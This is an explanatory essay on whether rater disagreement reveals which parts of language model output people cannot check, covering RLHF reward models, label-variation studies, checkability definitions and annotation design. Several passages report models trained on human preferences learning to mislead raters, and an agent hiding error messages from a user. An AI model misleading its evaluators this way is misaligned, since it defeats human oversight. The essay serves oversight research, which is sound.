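# Rater disagreement as a sign of what people cannot check in language model output

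## Why disagreement between raters might show what they cannot check

Companies that build language models pay people to judge how good or accurate the models' writing is. These raters often disagree. Five raters given the same answer may agree on most of it and split over a single sentence. Researchers long treated such splits as a nuisance, but over the past decade or so, more and more of them have come to treat the splits as information about the text, the task or the raters. Someone who supervises a language model might hope, more specifically, that raters split where they had no way to check whether the model was right.

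Suppose a user asks about the Forth Bridge in Scotland and the model answers in four sentences. Five raters, each with two minutes and a short encyclopedia entry on the bridge, mark every sentence correct or incorrect.

| Sentence | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Rater 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It carries trains across the Firth of Forth. | correct | correct | correct | correct | correct |
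| It opened in 1890. | correct | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| John Fowler and Benjamin Baker designed it. | correct | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| Its builders used about 6.5 million rivets. | correct | incorrect | correct | correct | incorrect |

Each sentence here is a span, a stretch of the output that receives its own rating, and each mark is a label. Researchers usually reduce the five labels to one by keeping the most common, called the majority label. For the rivets this is "correct", so the fourth row looks the same as the other three. They can instead keep the shares, 60% correct and 40% incorrect, which they call a soft label.

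A natural guess about that row is that the encyclopedia entry gives the railway, the date and the engineers but no count of rivets. Raters who can look a claim up tend to end in the same place, because the source pulls them there. Raters who can't look it up fall back on whatever they have, perhaps a feeling that the number sounds high, perhaps trust in a model that got the first three sentences right. Those hunches differ from person to person, so the labels scatter. Run backwards, this reasoning gives the hypothesis: a split marks a span that was uncheckable, meaning that raters of this kind, with this much time and these sources, could not settle whether it was true. (Give them an engineering history of the bridge and the same sentence may become checkable.)

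Disagreement is an appealing sign because it can be measured from the ratings alone, without knowing the correct answer. But it can miss answers that raters didn't check, since five raters who share a habit of saying yes would all mark an answer "correct" without checking it.

### How ratings shape a model

Developers use ratings to train language models as well as to grade them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview of the training method of that name, describes the standard sequence. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text and train it further on good answers that people wrote. They then show raters two or more of the model's outputs for the same prompt and ask which is better. They use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any output a number. Finally, they adjust the language model so that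 its outputs get higher numbers.

In the widely used Bradley-Terry form of the reward model, the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B is

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r_A − r_B),

where r_A and r_B are the two rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and the further r_A rises above r_B, the closer the probability comes to one. As Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, explain, developers commonly fit this formula to the majority vote, so that a three-to-two split enters training as the same fact as a unanimous choice. Reward models trained this way favoured one output about as decisively where raters had split as where they had agreed. Training on every individual label did not cure it.

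Developers still rely on such judgments. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing among the jobs that crowd workers do for it. OpenAI said in *Expanding on Sycophancy* (2025) that it had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users as a reward signal. It also looks at users' ratings and side-by-side preferences when it tests a candidate model on a small group.

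A developer therefore has a reason to care which parts of an output raters can check. Raters with the encyclopedia entry will approve "1890" as the bridge's opening date and reject "1910", and training can use that difference to push the model towards the truth. But if raters approve "6.5 million rivets" and "9 million rivets" equally often, a model that invents the number is rewarded as much as one that gets it right, and if they prefer a precise number to no number, training rewards inventing one. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves that failures, including deceptive ones, can emerge when a human evaluator sees only part of what a model did. A map of the uncheckable spans would show the developer where ratings give no information about truth, and so where to bring in an expert or a better source.

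### From noise to information

The older view of disagreement assumes that every item has one correct label. If so, two raters who differ can't both be right, and high agreement is a sign of good data. Project leaders therefore took majority votes, had raters talk out their differences, or dropped the items raters disagreed on.

In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) listed seven "myths" of human labelling, among them that there is one truth per example, that disagreement is bad, and that detailed guidelines help. Their evidence came mostly from a task in which people read a medical sentence and chose the relation it expressed between two highlighted terms, such as "treats" or "causes". One sentence called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, and every rater chose "treats". Raters split over another sentence, which reported that DDT was used in the Second World War to control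 the insects that carry typhus when antibiotics were in short supply. A careful reader can infer that antibiotics treat typhus, since the shortage would not otherwise matter, but a more literal reader finds no clear relation in the sentence. The disagreement reflected the sentence's vagueness, which a majority vote would have hidden.

Aroyo and Welty also got the same relative spread of answers with 15 to 20 raters per sentence as with any larger number up to 50, which one wouldn't expect if each new rater merely added random slips. They found that stricter instructions removed disagreement without improving the data. They give the example of official guidelines under which the sentence "Monica Lewinsky came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital" places Lewinsky in the capital. Raters who follow these guidelines will agree with each other but will be wrong on the plainest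 reading of the sentence.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) ran a more formal test in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*. They used natural language inference, a task in which raters judge how likely one sentence is to be true given that another is true. They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five existing datasets and showed each pair to 50 raters, who answered on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". They then removed raters who gave too few usable answers or whose answers correlated poorly with everyone else's, which left 496 pairs with an average of 39 labels each.

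If disagreement is noise around one true answer, the labels for a pair should form a single peak, perhaps a wide one if the pair is hard. If people understand the pair in two different ways, there should be two peaks, and the second should appear again in labels from other raters. To test this, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski held back ten labels per pair, fitted both kinds of curve to the rest, and checked which predicted the held-back labels better. Most pairs showed consensus. But in about 20% of them, a second group of judgments carried more than a fifth of the weight, and in general the extra peaks helped to predict the held-back labels. In one such pair, raters disagreed about whether swatting something is necessarily forceful, and collecting more ratings makes a disagreement like that clearer rather than removing it.

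Extra context did not make raters agree more when Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested its effect. They used new items, which raters saw as single words, as sentences, or with a full paragraph of background. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call this part of the work exploratory, with reason, because a paragraph takes more effort to read and tired raters give more scattered ratings. A second measure, how much better several humps fit the ratings than one, is harder to explain by tiredness. It rose from 0.11 for words to 0.21 for sentences, then stayed level at 0.22 for paragraphs.

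Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, proposed "human label variation" as a common name for plausible differences between labels, as opposed to errors such as slips of attention. Plank preferred "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" suggests that only one side can be right. Plank sorted earlier methods into those that resolve variation, by voting or filtering, and those that keep it, for instance by training on soft labels. Plank also urged researchers to publish every rater's label instead of the aggregate, but left open the problem of how to tell errors from variation.

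Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, discuss preference data, where raters say which of two model outputs they like better. *Selbstzweck* is German for an end in itself. They argue that variation in these ratings is worth preserving whether or not it improves the model's performance, because it records that people hold different values. If one rater wants brevity and another wants warmth, a single consensus label hides that both preferences exist. They compare this to courts, which issue one binding ruling but keep the dissenting opinions on file.

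Researchers studying subjective tasks largely accept treating disagreement between raters as signal, an approach that *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) describes as "now established". However, Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed papers published between 2020 and 2025 at seven leading conferences, criticise a "consensus trap" in which labelling projects still treat disagreement as technical noise.

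### Carelessness and unclear instructions

Disagreement can also show that a worker "is not doing a good job", as Aroyo and Welty said. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) argue that inattention, vague guidelines and mistakes occur in every labelling project, and should be addressed with practice rounds, short sessions, clear instructions and a pilot study to see where people have trouble. They would keep disagreement as signal only where the task calls for raters' own judgment, such as deciding what counts as political speech. Where there is one observable answer, such as how often the name Susan occurs in a document, a dissenting label is most likely wrong.

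There is good evidence that some of what looks like variation between raters is ordinary error. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four raters labeled 500 inference items and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, the same four judged all the reasons, including their own, without names attached. In 188 of the 500 items (37.6%), at least one label no longer had the support of anyone who had given it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers dropped labels that raters no longer stood by (the self-check), and to 0.69 when they kept only labels that a majority of the other raters accepted (the peer check). The items came from a pool already known for disagreement, so the error rate may not apply to other data. Some variation also remained, as the average item had 1.76 different labels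 at first, 1.50 after the self-check and 1.28 after the peer check.

The same dataset can contain both noise and informative disagreement, and the two can look different. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports on raters who labelled the sentiment of political texts in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Their most common disagreement, between "negative" and "neutral", stayed steady from batch to batch, and it reflects an indirect way of criticising that falls between statement and complaint. In the later batches, overall agreement fell because confusion grew between all the labels at once, which fits raters working without paying close attention. Better scheduling and supervision could remove the second kind of disagreement without affecting the first.

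### What the disagreement is about

So disagreement carries information once the part due to carelessness is removed, but the classic studies hardly address whether that information concerns what raters can check. In the typhus task and the inference tasks, the raters had the relevant text in front of them and no outside fact to look up. They disagreed about how to read a sentence, which is why more background did not help Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's raters. Knowledge did not settle the disagreements among Aroyo and Welty's medical experts either. They agreed with one another on only 30% of the sentences, and sometimes marked a relation because they knew it to be true, whether or not the sentence expressed it.

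The bridge has a definite number of rivets, so disagreement about that number doesn't reflect different values or a legitimate minority perspective that should be preserved. In that respect, the rivets are like Kraus and Kroll's count of Susans. But if the hypothesis is right, the disagreement is still informative, and more careful raters would not remove it, because carelessness did not cause it. The debate over whether disagreement is noise or signal has no obvious place for a case where one answer is true and honest, attentive people are guessing. Plank's account comes closest, since it includes the rater's own uncertainty as a source of variation, along with ambiguity in the text and genuine difference of opinion. However, a label alone doesn't show which of these sources produced it.

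Evidence from model outputs suggests that guessing may account for a modest share of disagreement. Zhang and colleagues examined samples of split preferences from two datasets. Errors in the outputs played a part in 14% of the splits in one dataset and 24% in the other. They note that errors "can be difficult to detect", as the hypothesis requires, but add that raters may also notice the same error and weigh it differently. Length and level of detail played a part more often, in 38% and 44%. However, these raters were choosing the better of two whole answers, and taste should matter less when raters judge whether a single sentence is true.

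Disagreement can also come from the raters themselves. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of the judgments that Weber-Genzel and colleagues collected, traces much of the disagreement to stable habits of individual raters and to which raters tended to agree with each other, not only to the difficulty of the items. This is a problem for a checkability score, which has to describe the span. If two of the five bridge raters are suspicious of all large numbers, the split over the rivets reflects their suspicion rather than how hard the rivet claim is to check.

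*Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) describes circular reasoning about subjective tasks. People take disagreement as evidence that a task is subjective, then use its subjectivity to decide how much of the disagreement is genuine. The same mistake is easy to make with checkability. If a span is called "uncheckable" because raters split on it, no result could count against the hypothesis that disagreement shows what raters cannot check. The term needs a definition that someone could apply to the rivet sentence before any of the five raters had seen it.

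## Defining "uncheckable" without counting missed errors

Under the simplest definition, a span is uncheckable if it contained an error that the raters missed. Nobody could use that definition to test whether a model's errors fall mainly where raters cannot check, which is what a developer most wants to know.

If "uncheckable" spans are defined as the errors that raters missed, errors will be concentrated in those spans for any raters who missed at least one. Suppose a model's output has 100 spans, 20 of them false, and the raters catch 12 of the 20. The 8 they missed are the uncheckable spans, and all 8 are false, compared with 12 of the other 92 (13%). Raters who tossed coins would miss about 10 of the 20, and the error rate would similarly be 100% among the "uncheckable" spans and 11% among the rest.

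The definition also gives no score to the 80 true spans. If the Forth Bridge has about 6.5 million rivets, the raters had no error to miss, so the rivet sentence gets no score. If the model had written "9 million", the same raters might have missed the error, and the sentence would then count as uncheckable, even though their encyclopedia entry was equally useless for checking either number. Most of what a good model writes is true, so this definition would leave most of its spans unscored.

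### Whether raters caught the error

Counting missed errors is still a good way to study how well people oversee a model. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave raters three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. Each rater also saw which answer a model had chosen and its argument for it. The raters accepted 46.7% of the model's wrong answers before it was trained on a reward model of people's preferences, and 70.2% afterwards.

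That is strong evidence that the training made errors harder to catch, but it also shows why the outcome is a poor definition of "uncheckable". Wen and colleagues compared only questions that the model got wrong both times. Each question had two options, so the wrong answer was the same both times, as were the passage and the three-minute limit. Only the model's argument changed, so the outcome depended heavily on how persuasively the model presented a claim.

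Whether an error is checkable also depends on the rater's recent experience. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people oversaw an AI agent whose work sometimes contained a silent defect, one that caused no visible failure. They resolved 12 of 24 such defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. These numbers are small, but they are consistent with a larger literature on rare targets. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people missed fewer targets, and raised more false alarms, as targets became more common. In one of its studies, where a tenth of the items were targets, individuals missed more than half of the targets, so pooling more people's judgments didn't help. The same error could therefore count as checkable in a batch with many errors and uncheckable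 in a batch with few.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes a related argument about when people should rely on an AI's advice. Suppose an AI gives the same prediction for two identical loan applications, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. If we judge by outcomes, following the advice was right in one case and wrong in the other, although nobody could have told the two apart. Fok and Weld would rather judge a person's strategy by the results that person could have expected at the time. Checkability should be judged the same way, because it is about what raters could have found out.

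### The balanced verifiability metric

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, offer a more careful outcome measure. They wanted to know whether a model's justification, the reasoning it shows with an answer, helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. A rater first judges the answer alone. A rater then judges it with the justification in view. The truth of the answer and the result of the first judgment together give four cells:

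| | Rater accepted the answer alone | Rater rejected the answer alone |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| Answer is wrong | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

Within each cell, Zhu and colleagues take the share of second judgments that are right, and then average the four shares:

v_bal = ¼ (v_TP + v_FN + v_FP + v_TN).

With equal weights, a rater can't score well by agreeing with everything. If a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who always says "correct" is also right 90% of the time. But that rater scores 1 in both cells for correct answers and 0 in both cells for wrong ones, so v_bal is 0.5 out of a possible 1, the same as for random guessing.

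To compute the metric at scale, Zhu and colleagues used three language models as raters. They compared the models with 19 undergraduates on 40 competition-level maths problems, ten from each cell. Each student judged eight answers without a justification and eight with one. The students got a warning after three minutes and had no paper, calculator or search engine. They were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them, so the model's reasoning did not help them overall. Agreement between the models and the students was about 0.5 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) in the settings Zhu and colleagues went on to use. They call this high, but at that level the models and students can still differ considerably.

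They then followed two small open models through training. These are the results for Tulu3.1-8B on grade-school arithmetic problems:

| Training stage | Answers correct | v_TP | v_FN | v_FP | v_TN | v_bal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction only | 32% | 0.716 | 0.633 | 0.703 | 0.897 | 0.737 |
| After training on good answers | 66% | 0.955 | 0.872 | 0.717 | 0.872 | 0.854 |
| After training on preferences | 82% | 0.977 | 0.889 | 0.602 | 0.824 | 0.823 |
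| Final release | 88% | 0.974 | 0.897 | 0.656 | 0.830 | 0.839 |

Training on preferences made the model more accurate but its wrong answers harder to spot, with v_FP falling from 0.717 to 0.602. Zhu and colleagues suggest that more fluent justifications hid the cues that raters had used. They describe verifiability as stagnant over training as a whole, but in their tables v_bal rose by 0.05 to 0.13 from the first stage to the last for both models on all four benchmarks. Most of that gain came from correct answers, though, and v_TN fell in every case.

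Stronger models tended to have lower v_bal. On MMLU, a set of academic multiple-choice questions, DeepSeek-V3 got 83% right and the much smaller OLMo2-7B got 56%, but v_bal was 0.563 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.654 for OLMo2-7B. When raters had at first accepted a wrong answer, the model's justification led them to reject it 48% of the time for OLMo2-7B and 5% for DeepSeek-V3. Llama4-Maverick was one exception, with the highest v_bal on the competition maths and 90% of its answers right. Some results also rest on very few answers. DeepSeek-V3 got 98.5% of the competition problems right, which leaves about three wrong answers in a sample of 200.

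Zhu and colleagues also had a model rewrite the justifications without changing the answers. Simpler or more formal wording didn't reliably help, and neither did adding doubt to the answers the model was least sure of. Nor did picking one of five candidate answers by length or confidence. Raters did better when they got new information. In maths, v_bal rose by 0.02 to 0.08 when the rewriting model compared an answer with other attempts at the problem and pointed out where they differed. For factual questions, it rose by 0.03 to 0.09 when a stronger model checked each claim and the rewrite showed the verdicts.

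However, the metric can't score the checkability of the rivet sentence. A single answer is either right or wrong, so it can't fill all four cells, and v_bal can only describe a collection of answers. It treats each answer as a whole, and someone has to know which answers are correct. It also depends on which errors the model makes. A strong model's few remaining errors probably come from harder questions, so its low score may partly reflect the difficulty of the questions. And a developer who used v_bal to decide what is uncheckable, and then asked whether errors fall there, would again be reasoning in a circle.

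### Whether the evidence is within reach

A resource definition avoids the circle by leaving the raters' verdicts out. A span is checkable, for a given kind of rater with given time, tools and sources, if the evidence they can reach would settle whether it is true. All four conditions matter. Suppose that raters get a 400-page printed history of the Forth Bridge in place of the encyclopedia entry, and that the history gives the number of rivets on one of its pages:

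| What changes | Rater | Time | Tools | Source | Rivet sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | general reader | two minutes | none | printed history | uncheckable |
| Rater | historian who knows the page | two minutes | none | printed history | checkable |
| Time | general reader | two days | none | printed history | checkable |
| Tools | general reader | two minutes | text search | scan of the history | checkable |
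| Source | general reader | two minutes | none | fact sheet with the count | checkable |

A rater's budget can affect its accuracy a lot. The language models that Zhu and colleagues used as raters judged maths answers correctly 55% of the time when they had to answer at once, and 85% of the time when they could do a little working first.

Some published definitions of "verifiable" set no limit on the resources available to the checker. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) counts a statement as verifiable if it is specific and self-contained enough for a researcher to confirm or refute it from credible sources. The rivet sentence would meet this definition if "its" were replaced with "the Forth Bridge's", even though the five raters had no way to check it. *Decide less, communicate more* (2025) counts a medical claim as verifiable if a practical and ethical randomised trial that could support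 or refute it exists "or should exist". A claim can meet this definition before anyone has run the trial, although the people rating these claims had ten abstracts to work from.

Reading time is one way to measure the resources. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) counts the sentences of evidence a user must read to verify a claim. Three or fewer were enough for most claims, and six were enough for any claim if the evidence came in the best order. But with every ranking method it tested, users sometimes had to read ten or more. A rater's budget therefore has to cover finding the decisive evidence as well as reading it.

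Tools need testing too, because a tool can save time without making claims easier to check. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against a source document. Some had only the document, while others also had retrieved passages or an explanation written by a language model. Both aids sped up checking, but people given explanations relied more on the answers and caught fewer of the wrong ones.

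The resource definition is slow to apply, because someone has to look for the evidence under the raters' conditions. A failed search doesn't prove there was nothing to find. The definition also covers only what raters could check, and a rater with the fact sheet open may still not read it.

### A budget for questioning the model

Raters can sometimes question the model as well as read about the subject. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when a person with limited time and attention can do this reliably. They borrow from work in computer science on interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier tests the claims of a powerful but untrusted prover.

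In their main example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The claim breaks down into J requirements, such as that two sessions with the same speaker don't overlap. In each round, the organiser picks one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If the schedule has a conflict, a correctly done check finds it with probability at least 1/J, whatever the model replies. If the organiser does each check correctly with probability c, a false claim survives n checks with probability at most

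(1 − c/J)ⁿ.

With 100 requirements and c = 0.9, a schedule with a conflict could survive 20 checks 83% of the time. Reducing that to 5% takes more than 300 checks. But each extra check also gives the organiser another chance to slip and reject a good schedule. Even if the model always answers properly, the chance of doing 20 checks without a slip could be as low as 0.9²⁰, or 12%.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc therefore call a review (δ, γ)-certified if it is guaranteed to accept a false claim with probability at most δ and a true claim from an honest model with probability at least 1 − γ. In this formal version of the resource definition, a claim is checkable within a budget if some certified review fits that budget. The test is cautious, since a review without the guarantee might still work well in practice.

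Whether a person can check a claim can depend on how the work is divided. In one worked case, the claim is that a given table of numbers is the product of two matrices. A person who redoes the whole multiplication gets it right 93.8% of the time, so they are guaranteed to accept a false claim at most 6.2% of the time, which is above the 5% target. Five smaller random checks, with the same total effort, lower that limit to 3.3% and still lead the person to accept a true claim at least 91% of the time. The figures for human reliability are assumptions, and no people took part in the study.

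The rivet sentence shows a limit of this method. Raters can ask the language model where its number came from, and it may name a book and a page, but they can't check that reply without the book. In Zhang, Foster and Sedoc's model, answers that only clarify a claim add no evidence for it.

### Whether ratings would change with the truth

Another definition, the discrimination definition, counts a span as checkable if its ratings would change when the span was switched from true to false. *When Your AIs Deceive You* supplies the reasoning with an example in which an AI agent installs software and hides any error messages. The user sees the same clean log whether or not something failed, so a failure can't affect the user's rating.

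To measure discrimination, show the true version of a span to some raters and a false version to others of the same kind, and compute

D = P(accept the true version) − P(accept the false version).

If nearly everyone accepts "1890" and nearly everyone rejects "1910", D is close to 1. If 60% accept "6.5 million rivets" and 60% accept "9 million", or if everyone accepts both, D is 0. The span gets the same D whether the model originally wrote the true number or the false one, so true spans also get scores and the definition is no longer circular. D is closely related to v_bal: the raters' average accuracy on the two versions is (1 + D)/2, which is 0.5 when they can't tell the versions apart.

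Someone still has to know the truth and write the false version. The choice of false version matters because most people would reject "600 million rivets" without looking anything up. Raters might also react to awkward wording in the altered sentence. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which tests judges of research proposals, controls for this. It pairs each proposal with a subtly damaged copy and with a harmlessly reworded one, then measures how much more strongly the judge prefers the original to the damaged copy than to the reworded one. Its judges are language models, but the same control would work for people.

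Small groups make D unreliable. With ten raters per version and acceptance around 60%, chance alone often produces a difference of 0.2. Inattentive raters also lower D, even when the evidence is on the page.

A subtler problem with comparing D to disagreement is that the two are partly linked by arithmetic. If 60% of raters accept a sentence, D can't be higher than 0.6 if the sentence is true, even if nobody accepts the false version, or higher than 0.4 if it is false. An even split therefore rules out a high D, so a finding that raters discriminate poorly on split spans is partly guaranteed in advance. A unanimous "correct", however, is compatible with any D from 0 to 1. The resource definition has no built-in link to disagreement, provided that whoever looks for the evidence hasn't seen the labels. It is therefore the better standard for testing disagreement, while D is useful for measuring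 whether raters use the evidence they have.

### False, subjective and slow to settle

Under either definition, whether a claim is uncheckable is separate from whether it is false. "It opened in 1910" is false but easy to check against the encyclopedia entry, while the uncheckable "6.5 million rivets" may well be true. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc similarly say that rejecting a claim means not accepting it, rather than showing it to be false.

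An uncheckable claim is also different from a subjective one. Fok and Weld draw on research into how groups solve problems, which separates tasks with a demonstrably correct answer from matters of judgment or taste. The rivet count has a demonstrably correct answer, while "It is the finest bridge in Scotland" is a matter of judgment or taste that no budget would settle. Nobody could compute D for it either, because there is no agreed true version to compare with a false one. Vague claims are a separate case because a claim like "Its builders used an enormous number of rivets" needs a clearer meaning before anyone can look for evidence.

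Some claims are only slow to settle. In Wen and colleagues' study, raters with three minutes misjudged about 41% of the answers the model gave before its preference training, which is not much better than guessing. Yet groups of three to five readers with no time limit had settled the correct answer to each of those questions. For such claims, it is most useful to record the least time raters would need to settle them. Raters with three minutes can't check a claim that needs twenty minutes or one for which no record survives, but more time would help only with the first.

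## Collecting ratings for each part of an output

The five bridge raters marked whole sentences, chose between two answers and had two minutes with one encyclopedia entry. If they had marked different units, had other answers to choose from or used another source, they might have disagreed about different things. Depending on the set-up, raters can disagree about facts they all checked or agree on facts none of them could check.

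### Marked words, sentences or claims

In free marking, the most flexible method, raters read the whole text and highlight whatever they think is wrong. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, used it on 21 basketball reports that neural networks had written from game statistics. Three paid raters, who all played or watched basketball regularly, highlighted each error and gave its type and a correction. They found 418 errors, about 20 per report.

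Free marking shows which words a rater objects to, but it makes unmarked text ambiguous. In 160 cases, two of Thomson and Reiter's raters gave an error the same type and the third didn't. In 103 of those, the third rater had marked nothing. Thomson and Reiter looked at such cases and concluded that most were real errors the third rater had missed. So unmarked words may be ones the rater checked and found fine, or ones the rater never checked. A two-to-one split over a number might show that the number is hard to check, or only that one rater skimmed the paragraph.

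Raters also disagree about where an error starts and stops. One highlights "Boston Celtics" and another "the Boston Celtics", and Thomson and Reiter merged such pairs by hand. Raters can also reasonably mark different words as wrong. If a report gives Lou Williams the points and rebounds that belong to Solomon Hill, a rater can mark the name or both numbers. Thomson and Reiter told raters to choose the marking with the fewest errors. That rule doesn't help with "Joel Embiid led the Heat with 30 points", which a rater could correct by changing either the player or the team.

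Agreement can look much worse than it is when raters mark the same problem but start or end their highlights in different places. A common measure, intersection over union, divides the number of characters that both raters marked by the number that at least one of them marked. Suppose one rater of the bridge text highlights "6.5 million" (11 characters) and another highlights "about 6.5 million rivets" (24 characters). Their overlap is 11/24, or 0.46, even though they object to the same fact.

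A stricter rule about where spans begin and end reduces only disagreement about boundaries. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) told raters to mark the smallest stretches that would have to change for a model's response to match its source. They piloted the task with 17 raters, revised the guidelines and then had three people label every response. Agreement on whether a response contained any unsupported span still ranged from 0.39 to 0.55 across three tasks (1 is perfect). That measure doesn't depend on where the spans lie, so the raters must have disagreed about more than boundaries.

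Having raters judge fixed sentences removes the boundary problem and lets the rating form require an answer for every sentence. A rater can still click "correct" without checking (default acceptance), but a "did not look" option lets an honest rater report that they didn't check. However, one sentence can contain several facts. "John Fowler and Benjamin Baker designed it" names two people, and a rater who can confirm only Fowler has no good answer. Two raters may also disagree because each was thinking about a different part of the sentence.

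Extracted claims are smaller. Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025), in *VISTA*, used them to compare chatbots' statements with a reference document. A language model drafted a list of claims for each of 227 chatbot turns. Three linguistics undergraduates could then edit, delete or add claims before labelling them. For each pair of raters, Lewis and colleagues divided the number of claims on both lists by the number on either list. The average was 0.75, and the three pairs ranged from 0.68 to 0.83. (They also give an average F1 of 0.86, which expresses the same overlap on a more generous scale.)

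These three raters all started from the same draft, so people who split the text from scratch would probably agree less. Even with a shared draft, about a quarter of the claims on two raters' combined lists appeared on only one list. A claim that only one rater listed has no second label to compare, so Lewis and colleagues measured agreement on labels only for claims that matched.

Smaller units may make raters more careful. The chatbot turns came from datasets that already had labels, and the new raters disagreed with the old labels on 60 of the 227 turns. In 52 of those, they found something unverifiable in a turn originally labeled verifiable. Lewis and colleagues suggest that separate claims encourage closer inspection, but that differences in the instructions may also have contributed.

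Extracting a claim from a text may change its meaning. Rykov, Ionov and colleagues (2026), in *ENOKI*, warn that a missing modifier or date can lead a checker to assess a different statement. If someone drops "about" from "about 6.5 million rivets", a count of 6.53 million would make the claim false. Their software builds claims up in small steps and links each one to the words it came from. For instance, it separates "Enoki is cultivated in China" from "Enoki is cultivated in northern China". If the source supports only the first, "northern" is the unsupported word.

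Fixed claims tied to the original words seem the best choice for a checkability score. A researcher can draft the claims with a model, correct them once and give every rater the same list next to the full answer. Raters should be able to flag a claim they think misstates the answer, but not rewrite it, because they would then be rating different claims.

### "Correct", "incorrect" and "not checkable"

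If raters must choose between "correct" and "incorrect", nobody can later tell which labels were guesses, because a rater who guessed about the rivets gives the same kind of label as one who found "1890" in the encyclopedia.

Thomson and Reiter gave their raters a "not checkable" category for statements whose evidence was unavailable or would take too long to find. For example, a player's points total halfway through a season is slow to work out, and what the players were worried about is impossible to check. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) uses the same category name more narrowly, for facts that raters can't verify from the data provided. Its raters marked problems in model-written weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports. If a forecast mentions strong winds but the data contain no wind speeds, the claim is not checkable.

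Both schemes treat "not checkable" as a type of error, which makes them awkward to use for measuring checkability. A rater who finds the rivet count plausible but can't confirm it may leave it unmarked, because nothing seems wrong. Thomson and Reiter note that the uncheckable statements in their reports usually seemed to be errors, often about earlier games that the networks had no data on. A more accurate model would make more statements that are uncheckable but true.

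Thomson and Reiter's raters seldom agreed on the "not checkable" category. At least two of the three raters chose it for only six errors, and all three chose it for only one. All three agreed on 124 of the 184 errors that a majority called an incorrect number. A fairer comparison also includes errors that only one rater put in a category. When one rater called an error "not checkable", each of the other two did the same only 35% of the time, compared with 83% for "incorrect number". The 35% is based on only 23 uses of the category, and both percentages are probably too high because the counts leave out anything that only one rater marked as an error. Agreement across all error types was 0.79, so a good overall figure can hide a category that raters use inconsistently.

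Some of this inconsistency may be informative. In eight cases, the three votes were split between "not checkable" and "incorrect number", presumably because some raters had found a figure that the others couldn't find or had given up looking for. If so, the share of raters who say "not checkable" shows how hard the evidence is to find, and reducing it to a majority vote would be a mistake.

Kasner and colleagues report agreement across their six categories combined. Seven of the researchers marked the same 12 texts and reached an F1 of 0.44, where 1 would mean identical spans in identical categories. The researchers also audited 108 marks by crowd workers who had passed a qualifying test, and judged 49 correct, 31 incorrect and another 17 to be in the wrong category. A long list of categories therefore adds disagreement even where raters have noticed the same problem.

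Lewis and colleagues' raters did much better, with agreement of 0.83 across five labels: "verifiable", "contradicted", "lacking evidence", "out of scope" (mainly opinions) and a label for claims in which the chatbot declined to answer. The raters labelled 213 of 888 claims "lacking evidence" and only 8 "contradicted", so a choice between "correct" and "incorrect" would have suited this material badly. The 0.83 is for all five labels together, but the raters could hardly have reached it if they had often disagreed about "lacking evidence", which covered nearly a quarter of the claims. They also had an easier job than Thomson and Reiter's raters, because they only had to see whether a short document settled the claim and didn't have to decide when a search had gone on too long.

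Raters need a separate "unclear" option for vague wording, so that at least some disagreements about what a word means aren't mistaken for failures to find evidence. Thomson and Reiter found that some raters took a basketball team's "frontcourt" to mean three players and others two. They added a glossary, but it didn't always work, since people who thought they knew the word might not look it up.

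However, letting raters answer "cannot tell", which is called an abstention, can remove the disagreement that was supposed to reveal uncheckable claims. If all five bridge raters honestly abstain on the claim about the rivets, they agree perfectly instead of splitting three to two, and the claim looks as uncontroversial as the opening date.

Researchers can record both abstentions and disagreement by asking raters two questions about each claim. Raters first report what they found, with "nothing that settles it" among the options, and then give their best guess between "correct" and "incorrect". Researchers can then see whether raters abstain and disagree on the same claims. Asking both questions takes longer, and raters who have just said that they don't know may put little thought into the guess.

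### The number of raters and their independence

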